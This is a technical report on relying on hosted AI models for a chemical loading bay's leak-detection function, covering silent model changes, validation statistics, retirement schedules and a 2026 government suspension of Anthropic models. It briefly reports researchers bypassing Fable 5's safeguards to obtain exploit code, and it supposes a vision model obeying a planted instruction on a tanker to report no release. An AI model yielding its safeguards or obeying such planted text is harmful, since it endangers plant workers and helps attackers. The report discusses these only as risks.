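In tests on nine altered open models, B3IT reached an AUC of about 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best alternative that needed only output text, a version of model equality testing at temperature zero, had an AUC of 0.61 at that cost and cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT's AUC was still 0.87 when a model had been altered by only a single step of further training.

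Chauvin and colleagues also found at least one border input on up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints from 34 providers. Two Amazon endpoints were unusable because they hid the start of the model's reasoning, which could happen with other reasoning models too. Border inputs for one model were almost useless for another, so an operator whose bay has a backup model would need a separate set for it.

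A separate trial of 53 endpoints, each checked once a day for 23 days, found eight lasting changes. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. The new trial used a different detection rule and concentrated on the cheapest endpoints, so the higher figure doesn't show that providers in general have become less stable.

One of the eight changes had independent confirmation. On 29 January 2026, the provider Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many weights. The company recorded this in its public changelog, but the old name continued to work, so a customer who didn't read the changelog might not have noticed. Two more of the changes, at the providers Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may have been similar swaps, since both involved a model that Together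 AI had just replaced.

The trial counted a change only after the new pattern had lasted four days. That is sensible for a survey but slow for a safety function. The bay could run a fuller test after an earlier, less certain signal, since a false alarm would use only a few hundred calls.

### What a change detector can miss

Many detected changes are harmless to the customer. In one of the 37 suspected cases from 2025, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the provider made a cosmetic change to how it divides text into tokens. Parasail's move to new hardware may not have affected the quality of its answers. If the bay stopped loading after every alarm, it would stop about 0.86 times a year for each model it uses, based on the average rate of change. Those stops would probably be manageable, but not the stops caused by a provider like DeepInfra, where nearly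 every check found a change.

An alarm does not identify its cause. *CertClaim* (2026) explains that several methods for catching dishonest providers compare a service with one reference configuration, and so flag an honest change of software as a switch to another model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that whether its method can detect 4-bit compression depends on the model and the questions asked. The operator doesn't need to know the provider's motives before acting, because an honest change can also cause missed releases.

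A harmful change that goes undetected is more dangerous than a false alarm. The letter "x" will never set off a filter for chemical hazards, so sending it can't reveal a change to that filter. Because it contains no image, it may also miss a fault in the part of the system that resizes and reads pictures. If the detector contacts the provider directly, it also misses any change to the prompt or choice of model on the integrator's server. The operator can reduce these gaps by sending a fixed camera frame with the bay's usual instruction along the usual path, and comparing the logprobs of the first word of the verdict between tests.

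Monitoring can also miss partial changes. If 1% of requests go to a different model at random, there is a 79% chance (0.99²⁴) that all 24 of a day's hourly probes reach the right model. On the other days, one or two replies from the different model barely change the average of the 24. The monitor that Leshin and colleagues built detected a new model, different serving software and 8-bit compression at the next hourly check, but it took 18 checks to detect a small temperature change, from 0.7 to 0.6.

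### How many test clips the operator needs

A change detector can show whether the model's answers have changed, but not whether the model still recognises releases. To check that, the operator needs a fixed set of test clips with known answers. Each clip should contain several frames taken 5 seconds apart and should be tested with the real instruction and counting logic. If the model misses a release in one frame but catches it in the next two, the clip may still count as a success.

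Suppose the model misses a fraction p of releases. The chance that it passes n independent clips without a miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model misses 1% of clips on average, the probability that it misses none of 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or just under 5%. So if the model misses none of 300 clips, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. In general, zero misses in n clips indicates a miss rate below about 3/n at the same confidence level, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 clips with no misses.

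The bay needs more than 300 clips because missing answers already use 0.006 of its allowed 0.01. Even if the valve, cameras and controller never failed, the model could miss at most 0.4% of releases, and showing that takes 3/0.004 = 750 clips without a miss. If the operator reserves half of the remaining 0.004 for that equipment, the number doubles to 1,500.

A miss in the test doesn't necessarily rule the model out, but the proof then requires more clips. The table gives the approximate number needed for 95% confidence.

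| Misses in the test | To show a miss rate below 1% | Below 0.4% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 750 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 1,190 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 1,575 | 6,300 |

The operator has to choose the number of clips before the test, because someone who adds clips until the result looks good enough will overstate the confidence. An integrator who rewords the instruction until the model passes all 300 clips and then reports a perfect score will also overstate it. The final test has to use clips that were not used for tuning.

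The clips are also hard to obtain. At one real release every five years, filming 300 at the bay would take 1,500 years, so the operator would have to stage releases with harmless vapour, borrow footage from other sites or generate images artificially. Three hundred excerpts from one staged release count as little more than one trial, because a model that recognises the first will probably recognise the rest. The 95% also applies only to releases like those in the set. If every clip shows a thick white cloud in daylight, the test doesn't measure how well the model recognises a thin one at night.

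False alarms are much easier to test because ordinary frames are plentiful. By the same rule, 30,000 independent frames without a false alarm would show a rate below one in 10,000. The bay produces that many in less than two days, but two days of calm weather would not test steam, rain or low sun.

After the first full test, the operator can repeat a smaller one to look for changes. Running the same 300 clips every day for ten days can reveal a fault that affects only some requests or only busy hours, though it is not equivalent to testing 3,000 different clips. The operator can also compare the results clip by clip. If the model used to recognise a clip on every run and now misses it half the time, something may have changed even if the overall score is still good.

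The smaller the change the operator wants to catch, the more clips the daily test needs. If the model's miss rate rises to 0.5%, which is too high for the bay, it still has a 22% chance of passing 300 clips without a miss. If it starts to miss 20% of releases, its chance of passing 30 varied clips is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. With four frames in each clip, the 30-clip test takes 120 calls, as many as the bay makes in 10 minutes of normal operation. It would almost always catch such a change within a day, whereas the first of Anthropic's 2025 bugs lasted 30 days.

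## Model retirement and the time needed to revalidate

When a provider retires a model, that is, stops serving it, the operator has to replace it, even if it recognised every test clip at the loading bay. Providers announce retirements in advance, and the operator has to choose a replacement, prove that it recognises releases and put it into service before the retirement date.

### What the providers promise

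OpenAI promises six months' notice before retiring most models, while Anthropic promises 60 days in *Model deprecations*. Microsoft, which sells models from OpenAI and other companies through its Azure cloud, sets a model's retirement date when it launches the model. Google's Gemini API for developers and its separate cloud platform follow different rules. The newest Gemini API entries in the table come from a copy in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Model lifetimes in the table start at the release date or the date in the model's name.

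| Service | Page as of | Notice | Typical life | Calls after the date | Automatic upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 November 2026 | At least 6 months; 3 for specialised models; sometimes 2 weeks for previews | 12 to 29 months | Refused | No |
| Anthropic | 3 December 2026 | At least 60 days | 12 to 25 months | 404 error | No |
| Gemini API | 3 December 2026 | Up to 29 days in recent cases | 2 to 17 months in recent cases | Sent to a newer model | Yes |
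| Google Cloud | 1 May 2026 | Date announced once the next stable version is out | 12 to 16 months | Usually a 404 error | Only for aliases |
| Azure | 18 May 2026 | Date set at launch; email at least 60 days before | 18 months | 410 error | Yes on standard deployments, unless the customer opts out |

Anthropic gave customers about six months' notice of the model retirements it announced in January and June 2025. For every retirement announced since December 2025, it has given only 60 to 62 days, and its minimum is 60. The eight models it retired in 2026 had a median life of about 13½ months. Anthropic guarantees each new model for a year, so Claude Opus 5.5 will remain available until at least 22 September 2027. The guarantee for Haiku 4.5 ended on 15 October 2026, so the operator of a bay that used it could now receive 60 days' notice at any time.

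OpenAI sometimes gives less than six months' notice. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. OpenAI allows itself shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it cites no such reason for these models in its list.

Azure's fixed retirement date is the easiest to plan around, but Microsoft names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days beforehand, to avoid recommending a model that will soon be out of date. Microsoft grants no extensions. After 12 months, only Azure subscriptions that have already deployed a model can use it. An operator that opened a second bay under a new subscription might therefore be unable to use the model it had validated for the first.

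The retirement date also depends on who sells the model. In June 2026 Microsoft listed GPT-4.1 for retirement on Azure on 14 October, three months before OpenAI's date. GitHub (2026) gave a month's notice that its coding assistant Copilot would drop Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic will serve until at least February 2027. The bay's integrator could also drop a model before its provider retires it, so the operator needs both companies' dates.

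### Retirement by rerouting

When Google retires a general-purpose Gemini model from its developer API, it now often redirects calls to a newer model instead of refusing them. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later, on 8 October, it recorded that all calls to that name were going to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October, will last nine weeks. On 1 December, Google gave two weeks' notice that calls to Argon would go to Gemini 4 Carbon. According to Releasebot, Google warned that Carbon can think longer about complex tasks and told customers to check their timeouts. The bay allows 12 seconds for an answer, so its timing tests would have to be repeated within those two weeks.

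The older Gemini 2.5 models lasted much longer, but their retirement dates were hard to follow. In May, Google Cloud said it would not retire them before 16 October 2026. On 3 August, Google removed the shutdown dates from its developer pages, according to *Gemini Docs*, Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to those pages. On 18 September, Google told existing users that the models were not deprecated and would stay "until further notice". It gave that notice on 2 November and began rerouting requests for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 1 December. An operator who followed every announcement might have cancelled its migration work in September, then had 29 days from the November notice to complete it.

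Providers can also postpone a retirement date, but operators can't plan on an extension. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that one image model's retirement moved from October 2026 to March 2027.

Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026) argues that a reroute is worse for customers than a shutdown, because calls keep succeeding while a different model answers them. For a safety function this is clearly right. Suppose the new model misses 5% of releases at the bay and the operator takes 93 days to finish testing it. Over a year, this adds

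0.05 × 93/365 = 0.013

to the PFD, more than the bay's whole allowance of 0.01. A shutdown would have made every call fail, and staff would have stopped loading within minutes. The operator can turn a reroute into a shutdown by having the controller reject any reply that names a different model. On Azure, it can choose the setting that switches automatic upgrades off, after which the deployment simply stops working at retirement.

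Some calls will fail after a change of model because new models reject settings that old ones accepted. Gemini 2.5 customers had to remove sampling parameters, such as temperature, from their requests. Anthropic's newer models also return an error if a customer sets temperature to anything but the default. These restrictions affect monitoring too, since the border-input method for detecting silent changes relies on a temperature of zero. An operator who moves to one of these models may need a new change detector as well as a new validation.

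### When the replacement does worse

A newer model is usually better on average, but a loading bay needs it to be at least as good as the old one at one particular task. In *Please don't discontinue Gemini 2.5 Flash* (2026), a thread on Google's developer forum, one customer reported that Gemini 3 Flash did worse on internal tests, even after changes to the prompts. Another said that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the closest alternative in speed and performance, was not nearly as good. Neither published any data, and customers whose migration went well have little reason to post. Still, both had their own tests and found the problem before the switch, which many customers could not have done.

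A replacement can also be unusable because of where it runs, however accurate it is. *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1* describes a family wellness app whose developer had to keep processing in Canada, but the recommended models seemed to be available only from global, US or EU locations. The bay's operator could have the same problem if its cameras film drivers' faces and number plates.

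### Why providers don't keep old models

Each model needs its own chips with its weights loaded, even when few customers call it. Anthropic says it would ideally keep every model available, but the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models served. OpenAI told customers in an email, reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, that it was retiring older models to improve reliability and make choosing a model easier.

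Suppose the smallest set of chips that can serve the bay's model costs $50 an hour, or $438,000 a year. The bay makes about 6.3 million calls a year, so if it were the model's last customer, each call would cost about 7 cents in chips alone. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a shutdown date. A large chemical company might pay that much for a model that protects 50 sites, but a single bay would do better to spend the money on gas detectors.

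Retiring a model can also improve safety. Microsoft can patch the software that runs a model without affecting its answers, but it can't fix a weakness in the weights without changing the model. An old vision model might, for example, follow a written instruction on a tanker to report no release. If only newer models resist this trick, an operator who keeps the old one remains vulnerable. Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model early, with less notice, if it finds a security or compliance problem. VentureBeat reported a similar argument that GPT-4o was fundamentally unsafe because it tended to flatter users and reinforce delusions.

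These are good reasons for a provider to retire models, but the customer bears the burden of each replacement. Anthropic lists forced migration and safety risks among the downsides of retirement. It has promised to preserve the weights of its old models and hopes to make them available again, but a plant that needs an answer every 5 seconds can't use a model while it is unavailable.

### Monitoring services that closed altogether

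Sometimes a provider withdraws a whole service without offering a newer version. Amazon Lookout for Equipment learned the normal behaviour of pumps, compressors and other machines from their sensor readings, and warned users when that behaviour changed. Amazon closed the service to new customers in October 2024 and set 7 October 2026 as its last day. It pointed users to anomaly detection in IoT SiteWise, its service for industrial data, where they would have to train new models and set new alarm thresholds.

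Microsoft's Azure AI Anomaly Detector looked for unusual values in any series of measurements. Microsoft stopped accepting new users in September 2023 and scheduled the service to close on 1 October 2026. As alternatives, it offered anomaly detection in its data platform, Fabric, and published the underlying algorithms as open-source software. The open-source software is better for a plant, because the operator can run it on its own computers for as long as it likes.

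Google's Perspective API scores comments for abuse, and many publishers and online communities have used it to decide which comments to hide or send to a moderator. Google announced that it would end the service after 2026 and would not help users migrate. A small forum that relies on Perspective to catch threats has to find and test another classifier by itself or go back to reading every comment.

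Customers of the Amazon and Microsoft services had two to three years' notice, which is far more than users of a language model get and enough time to replace a service carefully. But Amazon launched Lookout for Equipment only in 2021, and many of the machines it monitored will run for decades.

### Management of change

Process plants have formal rules for changes because changes made without them have killed people. In 1974, the operators of a chemical plant at Flixborough in England removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, without a proper engineering check. The pipe failed, and the explosion killed 28 people. A procedure called management of change is meant to prevent such accidents. Someone assesses what the change could affect, tests it, gets approval from a person with the authority to refuse, introduces it in stages and trains the staff before it goes live.

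In the United States, the federal process safety rule requires such a procedure for plants with large quantities of listed hazardous chemicals. It exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning a part that meets the same design specification. If the bay's pressure switch wears out, a technician can fit another of the same type that afternoon. A new model is not a replacement in kind, even if it does the same job through the same API, because nobody can write a specification for the model that predicts which releases it will miss. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for protective systems, requires an impact analysis for any modification to a safety function. Work must then return to the earliest design stage that the change affects, which for a new model at the bay is the original validation.

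### A timeline for the loading bay

Suppose the bay uses Claude Opus 4.5. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would retire this model on 22 January 2027 and recommended Opus 5.5 instead. The operator starts work the same day. The durations below are assumptions for a small team with other duties, and they leave out Christmas.

| Step | Time | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment and choice of model | 2 weeks | 23 November to 6 December |
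| Adapting the instruction and settings | 3 weeks | 7 to 27 December |
| Retest with clips, staged releases and timing | 4 weeks | 28 December to 24 January |
| Independent review and approval | 3 weeks | 25 January to 14 February |
| Trial beside the old model | 8 weeks | 15 February to 11 April |
| Staff training, new documents and switch | 2 weeks | 12 to 25 April |

The old model is retired two days before the retest ends. The bay then has no validated model for 93 days, until 25 April, and can load during that time only if something else protects it. The trial also can't run as planned, because it needs the old model to control the valve while the operator compares the two models' answers, and the old model is no longer available by 15 February. To fit eight weeks of comparison in before retirement, the trial would have had to start on 27 November, four days after the announcement.

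Testing the new model on 750 clips of four frames each takes 3,000 calls, or about four hours at the bay's normal rate. But if the model fails, staging fresh clips for the next test could take months.

The whole plan takes 22 weeks. The next table compares that with the notice that providers have promised or given.

| Notice | Length | Compared with 22 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's standard promise | 26 weeks | 4 weeks to spare |
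| Azure, once it names a replacement | 13 to 17 weeks | 5 to 9 weeks short |
| OpenAI, for GPT-4.1 | 13 weeks | 9 weeks short |
| Anthropic's minimum | 8½ weeks | 13 weeks short |
| Google, for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 weeks | 18 weeks short |
| Google, for Gemini 4 Argon | 2 weeks | 20 weeks short |

A determined operator could finish the work in eight weeks by cutting the trial to two weeks and rushing everything else. This would just meet Anthropic's minimum if the new model passed the first time. It would also put great pressure on the person who approves the change, because refusing would close the bay.

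It is better to start validating before the retirement announcement. If the operator had begun to validate Opus 5.5 at its release on 22 September 2026, it would have finished on 23 February 2027. Anthropic guarantees the model until 22 September 2027, so validation of its successor would have to start by 21 April. That would leave the team eight weeks between the two validations.

If each model lasts 13½ months and validation takes the first five, it protects the bay for about eight and a half. Over the plant's 25-year life, the bay would use about 35 models and have about five real releases. There would be roughly a 13% chance of a release while any one model was in service, so the operator would learn almost nothing from experience about whether its models work. A gas detector can build at least some record, such as catching two releases in ten years, because the makers of such equipment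 commonly support a product for a decade or more.

Operators can sometimes negotiate a longer notice period, which would give them more time to revalidate for each change but would not make changes less frequent. Keeping a local copy of an open model avoids the provider's timetable.

### How medical-device rules handle changing software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a similar problem with AI in medical devices. Manufacturers wanted to improve their models after approval, but each significant change could require a new submission. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance, and in December 2024 the agency published final guidance for devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended modifications, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and assesses their benefits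 and risks. If a later change follows the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can introduce it without a new submission.

An operator could apply this idea to the bay. The plan might allow any new vision model that passes 750 unseen clips without a miss, answers at least 99.5% of calls within 12 seconds and gives fewer than one false positive in 10,000 frames. The site's safety engineers would approve those limits once, without deadline pressure, rather than debating them every year as a retirement date approaches. This could shorten the impact assessment and review at the bay from five weeks to perhaps one or two.

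The plan works less well when the provider chooses the change. A device manufacturer can describe how it will retrain its model and on what data, but the bay's operator knows only what the provider publishes about a new model, so it has to rely almost entirely on tests. Relying on tests may be acceptable for a narrow task with clear right answers, such as recognising a release, but is much harder to defend for a chatbot that looks for signs of a mental-health crisis, where testers may disagree about the right answer.

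More importantly, under an FDA plan the manufacturer tests a new version before releasing it, and keeps selling the old one if the new one fails. Rerouting puts the new model into use before it is tested, and retirement removes the old model even if the new one fails.

Medical-device rules also cover software that the manufacturer did not write. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical software, calls it software of unknown provenance, or SOUP. Manufacturers may use it but must record its exact version, state what it must do and what it needs to run, review its maker's published list of faults, and plan for updates and obsolescence. A hosted model fits this category badly because a pinned model name identifies the weights but not the router and filters around them, and because providers report outages more readily than the kinds of image their models misjudge.

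Under FDA guidance on off-the-shelf software, the manufacturer of a higher-risk device also has to show how it will maintain the software if the original developer stops supporting it. If the software is an old operating system, the manufacturer can keep the installed copy, isolate it from the network and pay a specialist to fix faults. The bay's operator has no copy of the hosted model, so to meet the same requirement it would need either a second model from another provider, with a different retirement date, that has already passed the tests, or a way to protect the bay without a hosted model.

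## Access cut off by a government or by the provider

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers about an hour after the first public notice. The US government had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic saw no other way to comply in time. By comparison, Google's shortest retirement notice gave customers two weeks.

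### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, then found a way round Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

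Amazon contacted the administration on the night of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours early on Friday trying unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. The table lists the rest of Friday's events in US Eastern time.

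| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:00 | The government telephones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 17:21 | Anthropic receives a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| 20:50 | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 21:26 | Amazon announces it to customers of its cloud |
| 21:59 | In a logged test, API calls to Fable 5 start to fail |
| 22:03 | Anthropic reports errors on Claude Opus 4.8, the suggested replacement |

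Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the letter. IsDown (2026), which collects status pages, lists the suspension at 00:50 UTC under 12 June. The UTC date must be 13 June, because Lutnick had not yet sent the letter at 00:50 UTC on 12 June. The corrected time is 20:50 on 12 June in Washington. The failed call comes from a blog post by Willison (2026) with the same title as Anthropic's statement. Willison's script sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until the model stopped responding.

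In the letter, Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving access to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick did not explain the security concern, but Anthropic understood it to be the bypass that Amazon had found.

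Accounts differ on whether the 90-minute limit came with the written order or with the telephone call more than four hours earlier. Two law firms, HSF Kramer and Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), say it came with the order. Axios' source at Anthropic says it came with the call, which fits the later events better. A limit that started with the written order would have run out at 18:51, three hours before customers lost service. Anthropic also wrote later that the order took effect immediately.

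### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The problem is worse for API customers than for chat app users, because an API key identifies an account but not the person behind each call. At the loading bay, a camera makes the calls, and its operator might be an American company whose integrator employs a Canadian engineer to read the logs. Nobody had a procedure for deciding whether that counted as foreign access, let alone one that could be used on a Friday evening.

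Anthropic also had a legal incentive to cut off everyone, because it risked prosecution if it served one barred user but faced no comparable penalty for cutting off millions of permitted ones. Any provider in that position would probably do the same, so an order aimed at some users will tend to cut off all users until the provider can identify the barred ones.

Customers who bought the model through another company also lost access. Amazon's notice, preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), covers "all users in all regions". GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout its coding assistant the same day. An operator who called Fable 5 through Anthropic and kept Amazon as a backup would have lost both for the same reason.

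A different American provider would have been a better backup that week, but it is subject to the same government. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Two weeks later, after a government request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers. OpenAI's existing models stayed available, so operators who depended on them were unaffected.

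A future order might be narrower. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can separate its users next time, a bay in California might stay connected while one in Rotterdam loses its model. A narrower order would also be easier to issue, because fewer American companies would complain.

### Failed calls and rerouted calls

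Willison's last call returned error 404, which Anthropic also uses for retired models, with a message recommending Opus 4.8. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that in other products, running sessions began to fail while new requests silently fell back to another model.

Cosmic, a company that runs AI agents for its customers' websites, automatically moved agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. According to Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026), it left them on Opus 4.8 after Fable 5 returned unless a customer switched them back. This is convenient for a website, but if the bay's integrator did the same, an untested model would control the valve, possibly for months.

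Opus 4.8 also had trouble of its own just as customers needed it. Four minutes after Willison's call failed, Anthropic reported errors that IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) says lasted 12 minutes. In the previous 14 days Anthropic had logged six incidents naming that model. If such incidents started at random, the chance of one beginning within 10 minutes after the cutoff would be

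6/14 × 10/1,440 = 0.003

or 0.3%. Anthropic gave no cause, but a rush of displaced traffic is the likeliest explanation. A software fallback from one Claude model to another would have met those errors straight away.

The table shows a hypothetical case in which the bay depended on Fable 5. The suspension lasted 18 to 19 days, and the table uses 19. It also uses an assumed miss rate of 5% of releases for Opus 4.8 when given an instruction written for another model.

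| What the site does | Time exposed | Added to that year's PFD |
|---|---|---|
| Stops loading after 10 minutes without an answer | 10 minutes | 0.00002 |
| Switches to Opus 4.8 until Fable 5 returns | 19 days | 0.0026 |
| Switches to Opus 4.8 and validates it while loading | 22 weeks | 0.021 |
| Keeps loading without a model | 19 days | 0.052 |

The total allowance is 0.01. Stopping uses almost none of it but loses 19 days of loading. A manager who expects the model back on Monday might make the fourth choice one day at a time, even though it sounds reckless. In June, nobody could have told that manager whether the suspension would last a weekend or a year.

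An automatic alarm based on status pages might not have helped much either. IsDown rated Amazon's notice "minor", while Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) classed the same notice as a major incident. IsDown's daily log for Anthropic lists the suspension only under the day it began, so it shows no incidents on 13 and 14 June.

### The exemptions and the return of service

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives both dates but puts them one week apart. The second letter removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Anthropic said the listed organisations were American and that they operate and defend critical infrastructure.

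A chemical company might fit that description, but the exemption would have been little use to the bay. It was meant to give defenders their hacking tool back. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it did not cover Fable 5, the model on general sale, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". A site on the list would have had to move its safety function to a second unvalidated model, and a letter could then have ended its access to that model too.

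Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The figure of 18 days in some reports is the time until Lutnick's letter, and the figure of about three weeks is rounded up. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that Amazon's cloud customers could also use Fable 5 again on 1 July, though the regions that served it had changed.

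The restored service was slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and it acknowledged that the classifier would also block harmless coding requests more often. This would probably not affect the loading bay, because questions about it look nothing like hacking attempts. The operator would still have to rerun the test clips to be sure, because the model's name was unchanged and the operator could not tell from it whether the model's behavior had changed.

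The return was also conditional. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic committed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter contains no criteria for doing so and promises no notice or hearing. Customers can't see the detailed terms, so they can't judge how close their provider is to breaching them.

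### The legal basis

Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter. Under US export rules, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments first. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

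Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might reach military intelligence services in a few named countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown points out that nobody had used the second provision to restrict every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose.

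It is also doubtful whether using a model remotely is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" only if it releases the technology itself. A Fable customer sends a prompt and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code.

The government's best reply is that a rival could distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the essay notes that the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the compiled form of a program, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that a bill in Congress would grant the power Lutnick assumed he already had.

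A lawsuit is too slow to help a plant, even though those arguments may well be right. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company with Canadian staff working from Canada, sued on 23 June, when the models had been off for 11 days. It said the loss of Fable 5 had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asked the court to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week after the suit, following negotiations with Anthropic.

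Meanwhile, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked what criteria would decide whether access returned, how long the decision would take and who would make it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 18 June 2026). With those answers, the bay's operator could have made an informed choice between waiting for Fable 5 and starting 22 weeks of work on another model.

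### Why governments want to act quickly

Anyone with an account can exploit a weakness in a hosted model until the provider closes it. If Amazon's technique had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos, advance notice to customers would also have alerted attackers. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

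Kessler said that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". Mayer Brown is sceptical about the legal grounds but accepts that the reported hacking abilities give the concern some basis in fact. Plant operators also have a stake, because an attacker might use such a model to find software faults in valve controllers. A fast cutoff could therefore protect the bay even while it disables the bay's cameras.

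Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small and much older Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code for exploiting one of them. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and also thought the response was out of proportion. If Anthropic's tests are correct, the order deprived defenders of their best tool while barely hindering attackers.

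More than a hundred executives from cybersecurity and technology companies asked the government to reverse the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Many had been using Mythos to find flaws before criminals did, so the order interrupted protective work, though nobody has reported that it caused a physical safety function, such as closing a valve, to fail.

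An unnamed source close to the government told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the problem, and that officials would never have acted if the company had fixed it or paused access. Anthropic thinks governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts. The bay's operator needs different uses to be treated differently, which neither side discussed in public. A model that can find flaws in software is dangerous when someone can ask it anything, but nearly harmless when it can only look at a tanker and answer yes or no.

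### Other ways to lose access

A few months before the June order, the same administration had cut Anthropic off as a supplier. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow uses such as fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. The agency that manages federal purchasing cancelled a contract that gave several other agencies access to Claude, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports.

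Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* quotes a White House spokesperson as saying that the military would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of any Big Tech leaders". The language is combative, but it reflects a worry like the bay operator's, that a supplier will decide what its customer may do with a system the customer depends on. JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that Anthropic asked a court to declare the designation unlawful.

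This cutoff was much less disruptive for operators of safety functions than the one in June. Hegseth allowed up to six months to phase out Claude, which is long enough for the bay's 22 weeks of validation. The order required certain customers to stop buying, so Anthropic did not have to switch anything off, and everyone else kept the service.

The case closest to an industrial plant involved Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to the company, and staff lost their Outlook email and Teams accounts. Nayara said it had received no notice and had paid for its licences in full. It went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services by 30 July.

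Neither India nor the United States had imposed these sanctions, but an American company applied a European measure to an Indian customer in India. An operator therefore has to consider the laws of every place where its provider does business. The reported losses were in office software, which a refinery can do without for a week. If the same account had also provided a model that monitored for gas leaks, the suspension could have cut off that model too.

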